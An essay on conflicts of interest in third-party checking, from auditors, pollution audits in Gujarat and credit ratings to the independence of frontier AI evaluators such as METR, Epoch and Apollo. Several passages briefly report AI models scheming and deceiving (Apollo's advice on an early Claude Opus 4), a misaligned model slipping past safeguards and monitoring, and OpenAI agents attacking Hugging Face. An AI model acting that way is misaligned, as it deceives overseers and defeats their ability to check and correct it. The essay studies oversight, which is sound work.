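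If bias can be unconscious, an auditor's sincere denial is weak evidence of independence. In 2000 Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the American accountants' institute, told the SEC that its members "would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". He may well have meant it. Industry lobbyists also pointed out that nobody had shown a single audit to be tainted by consulting work. But unconscious bias leaves no written evidence, and Moore and colleagues compare expecting such proof to asking for proof that smoking caused one particular person's lung cancer.

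This theory predicts no evidence of intent, so it is hard to refute in any one case. Researchers can test it only by comparing many reports made under different incentives. Nelson, an accounting scholar, argued that the profession deserved trust and that researchers should collect more data before anyone reformed it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk. That is a reasonable position on how to act under uncertainty, but it doesn't establish how large the bias is.

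### When shading a report pays

Some checkers do calculate. A simple condition describes when one of them would gain by shading a report, which means making it more favorable than the evidence warrants:

d × V > q × L

Here d is the added chance of losing the client after an adverse report, V is the value of the client's future business, q is the chance that someone detects the shading, and L is the penalty if they do. The left side is the checker's average loss from being honest, and the right side is its average loss from shading.

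In an invented example, an auditor finds a serious problem at a client whose future business is worth $2.5 million. An adverse report would raise the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, so d is 0.4. If the auditor hides the problem, it has a 5 percent chance of being caught and penalized $10 million.

| Situation | Cost of honesty (d × V) | Cost of shading (q × L) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
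| Original figures | $1 million | $500,000 | Shading pays, by $500,000 |
| Detection rises to 20 percent (q = 0.2) | $1 million | $2 million | Shading loses $1 million |
| The client can't drop the auditor (d = 0) | $0 | $500,000 | Shading loses $500,000 |

With the original figures, shading stops paying once the chance of detection passes 10 percent. Doubling the penalty to $20 million instead would only make the cost of shading equal to the cost of honesty, and a small auditor might not have $20 million to lose. New business can also cancel the effect of a reform. Suppose a regulator has raised the chance of detection to 20 percent, with the penalty still at $10 million, and the auditor then sees a chance to sell the client another $2.5 million of consulting. The cost of honesty doubles to $2 million, which again equals the cost of shading.

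The condition does not account for the many auditors who would refuse to slant a report at any price, or for those who would slant one without knowing it. The threat of punishment has less effect on the second group, because they think they have done nothing wrong. For them, setting d to zero may work better than raising q, because it removes the motive for the bias as well as the profit.

It also treats the auditor as one person, although a firm may pay the penalty while one partner keeps the client and the bonus. It ignores bribes and the money an auditor can save by not doing the work. Finally, it assumes the auditor has found the problem. If the client controls the information well enough, the auditor can report honestly and still be wrong.

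### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996, its High Court created a system of environmental audits for plants that could pollute heavily. Auditors visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollution in its air and water, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator.

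On paper, the auditors had much of what a profession is supposed to have. Their teams needed degrees in relevant sciences and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports. The law also guaranteed them customers, since plants that did not submit an audit risked closure.

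But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants followed the new system and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system combined four changes, each affecting a part of the condition above.

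| Change | How it worked | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers chose each plant's auditor | Lowers d, because the plant can't replace a strict auditor |
| Central payment | Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool | Lowers d, and covers the cost of doing the work |
| Back-checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning | Raises q |
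| Accuracy bonus, second year only | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Raises L |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. They found that 56 percent of readings there were within the legal limits, but the auditors' reports implied that nearly 85 percent were. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, auditors reported 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The colleges found 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. Many auditors were apparently inventing figures that were under the limit but not low enough to stand out.

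The new system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still placed 39 percent of plants in that narrow band for particulate matter, while the colleges placed only 14 percent there. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where they had the new incentives, which differences in competence or character between firms can't explain.

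The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations, since it rarely closed a plant or cut off its power unless pollution was far above the limit.

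The average also depends on a few extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped these, the fall in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They saw good reason to think the extreme readings were real, because the plants had records of violations. Still, the evidence for more honest reporting is stronger than the evidence for how much cleaner the plants became.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began at the start of the second year, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the changes would have worked well separately. Auditors could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing figures if there had been no back-checks, and plants would still have looked for a lenient auditor without random assignment.

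The researchers followed the auditors for only two years, and the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with them. Under both systems, plants knew when the auditors were coming, so they could run their pollution controls that day. Back-checks suited this work unusually well, because a second team could take the same reading at the same outlet with the same equipment. Back-checks would be less decisive in work where two honest checkers often disagree.

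### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examines whether S&P's ratings rose when it began charging issuers. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, since it would have raised Moody's ratings of those bonds as well.

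The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category. In a 2011 summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues estimated that this saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. We would expect this pattern if the agency was trying to please valuable customers.

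Another explanation is that issuers who pay an agency may also give it confidential information, which could justify a higher rating. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) presents evidence that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default, and that their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. Both explanations could be true, because a paying client can supply better information and also get some favorable treatment. The higher ratings of the 1970s are therefore good evidence that payment changed the agencies' judgments, but weaker evidence that it made those judgments worse.

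Herpfer and Maturana measured the conflict more directly, using loans whose interest rates depend on the borrower's credit rating. Under one Disney loan from 2005, a downgrade from A to A− would have cost the company up to $225,000 a year, but a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing. If agencies considered only the risk of default, such costs should not affect how often they downgrade a company.

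Agencies were about 26 percent less likely to downgrade a borrower in a given quarter when the downgrade would cost the borrower one standard deviation more. They were especially reluctant to downgrade their most profitable clients. The pattern also held when commodity prices collapsed and the affected companies could hardly have hidden their troubles, so better concealment by borrowers is unlikely to explain it.

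Moody's and S&P later paid large settlements to the US government for inflating the ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and both renewed their commitment to quality. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that these events weakened the pattern in corporate loans. One possible reason is that it is almost impossible to prove that a single late downgrade was improper, so the settlements may have raised the penalty the agencies expected if caught (L) without much changing their chance of being caught (q).

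The least informed people probably lost the most. Banks that made the loans charged higher interest where the agencies had a greater conflict of interest, and they sold those loans sooner. Investors who bought the loans demanded much less compensation than the banks did.

Charging investors instead would not guarantee neutral ratings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which the paying investor's financial position biased participants' ratings. An investor who owns a bond, for example, would rather not see it downgraded. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might notice it.

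### Competition among checkers

Politicians have often proposed more competition as a cure for bad ratings. Moody's and S&P dominated credit rating until a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch's share grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare those industries in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011).

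Where Fitch gained more of the market, ratings from the two older agencies rose and became less informative. In one comparison, where Fitch had a small share of an industry, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share. Ordinary accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch had expanded, which suggests that default was not harder to predict there.

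Vehicle inspections show a similar effect. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of the test, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less. Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. With each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, a station passed roughly one more of every hundred cars that should have failed.

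Bennett and colleagues checked whether stations in crowded areas had instead learned tricks from each other or tested better cars. They looked at stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those run by a police department or a utility. These stations had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when more stations were nearby. New stations, which had few regular customers, were especially lenient when they faced competition.

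Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year. About 42 percent of drivers ordinarily returned, so d, the drop in the chance of returning, was around 0.05 if the 11 percent is relative, or 0.11 if it means percentage points. Bennett and colleagues give an example of a car that needs about $2,200 of service and repairs a year, half of which might be gross profit. If its owner had all the work done at one garage, failing the car would cost the garage roughly $50 to $120 a year on average. The test cost only $11, or $27 around New York City.

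In 2010 the state made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of stations, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. Losing a license is a more serious threat than most AI evaluators face, but it did not stop stations from giving customers what they wanted.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after it lowered its previously reported profits by $650 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, also sold Enron consulting services, and staff moved between the two companies. Andersen had internal specialists whose job was to keep its auditors accurate and independent, but senior people at the firm overruled their advice on Enron.

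When the SEC was considering its limits on consulting in 2000, Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, sent it a letter arguing that Andersen's double role was "valuable to the investing public". According to Moore and colleagues, David Duncan, the Andersen partner in charge of Enron's audit, wrote the letter.

Payment, staff moves, a shared outlook and influence over the rules were all present in Andersen's case, so we can't tell from it which did the most harm. Moore and colleagues hypothesize that Andersen's auditors gave way step by step, as in their four-year example. Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002.

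### Does reputation keep checkers honest?

Defenders of client-paid checking answer that a checker with many clients won't risk its reputation to please one of them. Becker and Milbourn quote Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, as saying "we are in a business where reputational capital is more important".

Some evidence supports this view in cases where the people who pay want accuracy. John Moody published the first ratings of securities in 1909, in a volume he sold to investors. No law required anyone to use them, yet Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt found in *The Value of Ratings* (2024) that his ratings changed bond yields and reduced differences in what investors knew. Investors would buy the book only if they thought his ratings were good, so his income depended on his reputation.

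Reputation may also have helped Moody's and S&P resist pressure before Fitch grew. Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency protects its name because it expects large profits later, and that competition reduces those profits. If they are right, reputation works best when a checker faces little competition, which is a problem for anyone who also worries about monopoly. Even then, reputation disciplines an agency slowly, because defaults are rare and may come years after the rating. It is also slow to discipline anyone who vouches that an AI model won't contribute to a rare disaster.

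Duflo and colleagues report some evidence from related research that auditors in Gujarat known for accuracy could charge higher prices. But a plant that wanted a clean report had a reason to look for an auditor known for leniency, and the false readings suggest that many plants found one.

Andersen's collapse shows that losing its reputation can destroy even a very large firm, but that threat did not prevent the scandals. Before Enron fell, another Andersen client, Waste Management, had overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and regulators found that Andersen had conspired to hide the truth. WorldCom, also an Andersen client, later reduced its reported profits by $9 billion.

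A firm's interest in protecting its reputation may also fail to influence the people who do the work. Losing a large client can end the career of the partner in charge. If the firm's reputation collapses, thousands of colleagues share the harm, and the partner may have retired by then.

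## How independent are the evaluators of frontier AI models?

METR takes no fees from the companies whose models it tests, so it can't lose a paying client over a harsh report, though it could lose access to the next model. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while doubts remained about the science and the field's independence.

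Independence depends on control over methods and publication as well as on funding. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when evaluators use their own judgment about methods and results, and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. It adds two practical requirements, that evaluators can run and repeat their tests and that they can continue the work over time. A group may meet only some of these conditions, for example if it can publish whatever it likes but relies on computing credits that will soon expire, or if it is well equipped but has signed away its right to publish.

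### Money, access and ties

| Organization | Money | Access to unreleased models | Control over publication | Links to developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations; no company payments, but free use of models | By agreement; employee-like access at Anthropic since October 2026 | METR, subject to developers' redactions | Social ties; office space shared with some developers' staff |
| Apollo Research | Grants and commercial work | By agreement | Apollo for its own papers, developers for their reports on new models | Joint research with OpenAI in 2025 |
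| AVERI | Donations, some from developers' staff | Needs none, because it audits nobody | AVERI | Founder used to work at OpenAI |
| Epoch AI | Mostly grants, some commissions | Mostly tests public models | Epoch, subject to its contracts | Staff left in 2025 to start a company that makes training environments for AI |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | By agreement | The institute, subject to confidentiality | Hires people from developers |

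None of the five evaluators can compel a developer to hand over evidence. The British government founded its institute in November 2023 without giving it legal power to demand access to a model, so even a state body depends on developers' consent. The institute is publicly funded and doesn't rely on developers' fees, but it can still face conflicts of interest. In July 2025 the government signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered both possible investment in British infrastructure and research with the institute. Ministers who want the investment have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which justifies watching the institute but isn't evidence that it has softened a result.

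Evaluators also depend on each other. METR lists the British institute as both a funder and a partner. If the two reach the same conclusion about a model, outsiders should count that as slightly less than two independent opinions.

### What refusing money achieves

METR gets most of its funding from donations and some from a small contract with the European AI Office. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies.

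The rule about employees is stricter than METR's earlier practice. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees. Her example limits were to exclude senior decision-makers and to keep such donations below half of METR's funding. Under those limits, engineers at a single company could have supplied 45 percent of the budget.

An employee who owns shares in an AI company gets richer when the company does well, and a nonprofit that hopes for more gifts from such employees may hesitate to damage the company. But a gift from one engineer carries no instructions from the employer, and some employees probably give because they distrust their employer's safety work. METR's ban on these gifts therefore turns away some people who want strict evaluators. METR can better afford to refuse their money than it once could, since it raised about $71 million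 in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

METR accepts free tokens, the units of text by which developers meter the use of their models, from the companies it examines. It uses a significant number of them for engineering and research as well as for evaluations. A developer could stop providing them at any time. Losing them would hurt METR's budget but wouldn't end its work, because anyone can buy access to a released model, and METR could replace many of the tokens that way. It couldn't buy access to a model that a developer hasn't released.

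AVERI, by contrast, disclosed donations from current and former employees of frontier companies, though not from executives, when it launched in January 2026. AVERI doesn't conduct audits, so a donor can't get it to soften one. But it wants to shape the standards that auditors will follow, and the accounting industry's campaigns showed how valuable it can be to influence the rules. If AVERI were biased toward developers, it would ask too little of them in its proposals. Its published proposal calls for considerably more access than developers usually give, which is evidence against such a bias. The donors' identities matter less for AVERI than they would for METR, but readers of its standards still have good reason to want AVERI to disclose them.

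In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside Anthropic, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluations, though it says that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither exists yet. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

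An investment of $200 million a year would be about 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so Accenture could survive a dispute with Anthropic. People at Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the partnership, are the most exposed, because Anthropic may be a very important client for them. Arthur Andersen was also much larger than its Enron account, but the partner in charge of that account depended heavily on it.

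### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI, a research institute known for its data on AI's growth, released the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. Mathematicians had written hundreds of original problems for it, and Epoch kept nearly all of them private so that models could not learn the answers from the internet. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgment of OpenAI's support to its paper.

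In January 2025 a user of the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them.

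Epoch's contract with OpenAI controlled what Epoch told its own contributors and the public, so this is a documented case of a developer influencing an evaluator. No cheating has been documented, and OpenAI may have kept its promise not to train on the problems. But a developer that holds the answers can gain an advantage without training on them, for example by trying several versions of a model and announcing the one that scores best.

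The released version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, compared with the 25 percent OpenAI had reported. The two scores are not directly comparable, because OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a different setup, the released model differed from the one it had announced, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. The gap is better evidence that outsiders should run the tests themselves than that OpenAI had misused the answers.

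Epoch then set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, and it promised to tell future contributors at the outset who was paying and who would see their work. It also withheld from OpenAI 20 of the about 50 problems in a harder set released later in 2025.

A hidden set lets Epoch compare a model's score on problems the developer has seen with its score on problems the developer hasn't seen, but the comparison can detect only large differences. Suppose a model's true success rate is 30 percent on both kinds, and Epoch tests it on 240 shared problems and 50 hidden ones. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points. The comparison would therefore reveal wholesale memorization but might miss a modest advantage from seeing the answers.

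The disclosure rule, unlike the hidden problems, lets mathematicians take OpenAI's ownership of a problem into account when deciding whether to write it. Neither change ended OpenAI's ownership of the original problems, and Epoch could not take back access it had already given.

### How access can replace fees

An evaluator of frontier models has only a handful of developers to work with, whereas an accounting firm that loses a client can look for another among thousands of companies. The models the evaluator most wants to study are also the ones that nobody outside the developer can use. If a developer shuts it out, the evaluator loses much of its subject matter. It can't examine models that only the developer's staff use, follow a model through training, or read the company's records of what went wrong. It can still test the public version, but only after the developer has decided to release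 it.

A client's future business can be valuable to an evaluator even if the client pays nothing, and this gives the evaluator a reason to shade its report. Access to unreleased models helps an evaluator publish, influence governments and recruit people who want to work on those models. It presumably also helps attract donors. An unpaid evaluator may fear losing these benefits as much as a paid one fears losing a fee.

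METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that an unpaid evaluator can still depend on the developer for access and evidence. Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. METR ran a small number of its own tests, but its main evidence came from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the summary so that readers could take them into account, but it did not mark any sentences Anthropic had changed.

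The dependence has limits. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and a developer that expelled it after a critical report might look as though it had something to hide. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, that it was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and talking to others, including Hugging Face. More evaluators will bring more kinds of expertise, but they also weaken METR's protection by making a strict evaluator easier to replace. There is a precedent in bond ratings, which became less informative as Fitch gained ground on two older agencies.

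Social ties could make an evaluator reluctant to criticize even if its access were guaranteed. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that many METR employees could not meet the rules for financial auditors, which treat having lived with or dated the people under audit as a conflict of interest.

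Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison fails on authority, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. The objection about friendships is harder to weigh. Research on auditors makes bias from such ties plausible, but the people who know enough to judge a frontier lab's work have often met its staff. METR has been open about its ties, which lets critics examine them but doesn't make them harmless.

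### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's terms with developers have improved considerably since its first projects, when it was still part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. After it became independent in December 2023, METR clarified that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements and had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found.

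| Work | What METR could see | The developer's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 pilot, published 2023 | Early versions, but not the final model | Nondisclosure agreement |
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 1, 2026 | Ten business days of access, plus Anthropic's own scores and answers | Could review and edit the summary |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 20, 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review; did neither |
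| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 5, 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR saw far more information in its last project than in the one before, but could publish a smaller share of the important information, so the table does not show steady progress toward openness. Greater access brings an evaluator closer to trade secrets, so the developer will want to remove more from the published report.

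Access also requires METR to keep secrets. Its confidentiality policy sorts information, including information about its relationships with labs and its funding, into six levels, from public to siloed within the organization (METR, 2026). There can be good reasons to protect such details, but outsiders then have to rely partly on METR to decide which of its ties they need to know about.

### The October review of Anthropic's risk report

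Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August 2026, assessed the catastrophic risks of the company's models. In a section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, the report argued that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It concluded that the overall risk was low.

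Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR. They read the internal version of the report but did not get the employee-like access that Anthropic announced five days before they published. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes to the wording after Anthropic's feedback and improved part of its methodology, but changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

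METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

These positions are compatible because METR and Anthropic relied on different parts of the argument. A misaligned model needs three things to cause a catastrophe: a harmful aim, the ability to act on it without being stopped, and a way past the company's safeguards. If the models are not capable enough, the risk is low even if nobody knows their aims and the safeguards are poor. METR agreed mainly for this reason, and gave much less weight to the safeguards or to how Anthropic had trained the models to behave well.

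METR's agreement is therefore weaker support for Anthropic than the headline suggests. A conclusion based on a model's limited capabilities is little evidence about the next model, whereas good evidence about safeguards might carry over. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports on later work in which METR thinks Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could well be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The faster models improve, the sooner someone has to redo an assessment that depends on their limits.

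METR's private access in October let it see examples in Anthropic's internal report that the company had withheld from the public version. The examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of METR's review learned that the public report was too reassuring, but they could not inspect the examples and decide how serious they were.

METR had access to the full report, but it was still judging an argument that Anthropic had built from evidence Anthropic had selected. Financial auditors and credit rating agencies often have the same limitation. METR may have been right to agree, but this kind of review would have been unlikely to find any problem that Anthropic had missed or left out of the internal report.

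### More access, more redaction

The project METR published in November was less exposed to this problem. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had roughly 2.5 full-time-equivalent staff working inside Anthropic. They interviewed employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, then made their own estimate of how fast AI research was speeding up. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis.

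METR used this evidence to challenge a judgment that mattered to Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

Outsiders have trouble checking METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers, which is plausible because details about how a company trains its models are commercially valuable. But readers especially need to see the evidence when, as here, it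 can reasonably be interpreted in several ways.

METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether its own findings depended on that material. It listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Boero (2026) had reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company would not be able to veto the conclusions of the six METR evaluators then working there. That right is valuable, but if evaluators can publish a conclusion and not the evidence for it, the public has to take the conclusion on trust.

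Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had recently explained why this is a problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that outside scientists should not have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard questions. They might have to trust that METR isn't lying, but should otherwise be able to read the evidence and form their own view. This would also let them tell which evaluators are competent, and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra thought METR had come fairly close to this standard in its August investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The November assessment falls well short of that standard, largely because of Anthropic's redactions.

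### What developers say assessments are for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes three uses for outside assessments. Assessors can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They can make the evidence more robust by using their own methods. They can also supplement the developer's staff, for instance when a company needs a biologist to design a test.

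In all three, the developer largely decides when to bring in assessors and how deeply they should look. Assessments complement the company's internal work and should produce recommendations that can inform its decisions. Assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary", and the company should protect its training data and the files that contain the model. The Forum even says that one type of third-party work, open-ended assessments, can involve people inside the company if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests.

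This is a reasonable way to obtain expert advice, since a company that wants help designing a biology test doesn't need to let the biologist publish a verdict on the company. METR, however, says its mission is to discover and publish evidence so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes, and it names the public and governments, as well as companies, as its audience. A confidential memo can be enough for an assessor who serves the developer, but it would not fulfil METR's mission.

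The Forum's four general principles for effective assessments are rigor, expertise, appropriate access and security. The Forum mentions independence of judgment elsewhere, and calls for sustainable ways to fund assessors. But the principles don't give assessors the right to publish unwelcome results or protect them from losing access if they do. They describe assessors' obligations to developers in more detail than developers' obligations in return.

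The rule of minimum information also fits poorly with the Forum's own account of confirmation. The Forum says that to repeat a test properly, assessors may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. Someone has to decide how much of this is necessary, and usually only the developer knows what it is leaving out.

Anthropic has since moved away from this position for some of its evaluators. In October 2026 it said it aimed for evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirements, but it needs Anthropic's permission to see anything Anthropic hasn't published, so it is operationally independent only in some narrower sense.

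### Who can evaluate at all?

METR can at least negotiate with developers. Adan and colleagues studied who controlled the work in 12 African projects from 2022 to 2025, where evaluators had much less bargaining power. They distinguish authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, which includes computing power, data, money and access to models.

African teams often designed their own benchmarks but depended on others for computing. The research community Masakhane, for example, designed a benchmark called Uhura but ran it through commercial services, with free credits from OpenAI. Another benchmark, IrokoBench, relied on five short-term sources of computing. In other projects, Africans had little say in the design. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a study of fetal ultrasound led from Barcelona, but African institutions neither designed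 the evaluation nor analyzed the results. The study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so a lack of expensive hardware can't explain why they did neither.

Among these projects, no team gained more than partial independence from control over design alone. Only two teams reached a high level of independence: Sunbird AI in Uganda, which had a foundation grant for its computing, and a South African team, which used its university's hardware and rented cloud services. These cases illustrate the link between infrastructure and independence better than they test it. Adan and colleagues concede that the link is partly built into their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

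In each of three joint tests by the international network of government AI institutes, most of whose members are rich countries, the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from annotating answers in Kiswahili to writing new tasks about fraud and impersonation, but the public reports don't show it running a model. Canada's institute had no documented role in running models either, so national wealth doesn't fully explain which institutes ran the models. We can't tell from the documents whether either country wanted a larger role.

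The division of work may affect the results. In the 2025 test of AI agents, automatic grading was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the exercise, and Kenya's had no control over the grading tools. Adan and colleagues don't claim that this caused the errors, but it meant that the people best placed to notice them had little power to correct them.

By this analysis, METR is well resourced but still dependent. It designs its own studies, and its philanthropic grants would count as resources it controls. Its free tokens would count as only partly under its control, and developers control its access to unreleased models. None of the African projects documented access to a model before its release, so their findings came too late to affect the release decision. If developers choose evaluators mainly for their reputation and security, the same few organizations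 will keep getting access, and their view of which risks matter will shape what everyone else learns.

### Documented influence and critical findings

In three clear cases on the public record, developers had influence over what evaluators told the public. OpenAI's contract kept Epoch from disclosing who was paying for FrontierMath, Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its Mythos 5.1 test, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment. None of these cases shows that an evaluator changed a conclusion to please a developer.

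Free tokens, shared offices, friendships and employees' donations are weaker evidence that evaluators lack independence. They expose evaluators to influence, which research on auditors gives good reason to take seriously, but nobody has shown that any of them changed a particular finding. That is not very reassuring, because unconscious bias tends to show only when researchers compare many reports. By November 2026 METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, far too few for such a comparison, and each covered a different argument or set of models.

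Evaluators do publish criticism. METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, and released both versions of the review so readers could compare them. Apollo Research went further in 2025 and advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic published that advice itself and released a later version of the model.

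Such findings show that an evaluator will sometimes report conclusions a developer doesn't like, and that the developer will sometimes let the public see them. METR's case also suggests that criticism doesn't automatically end a relationship, since its staff began their eleven weeks at Anthropic three months after its critical review in May.

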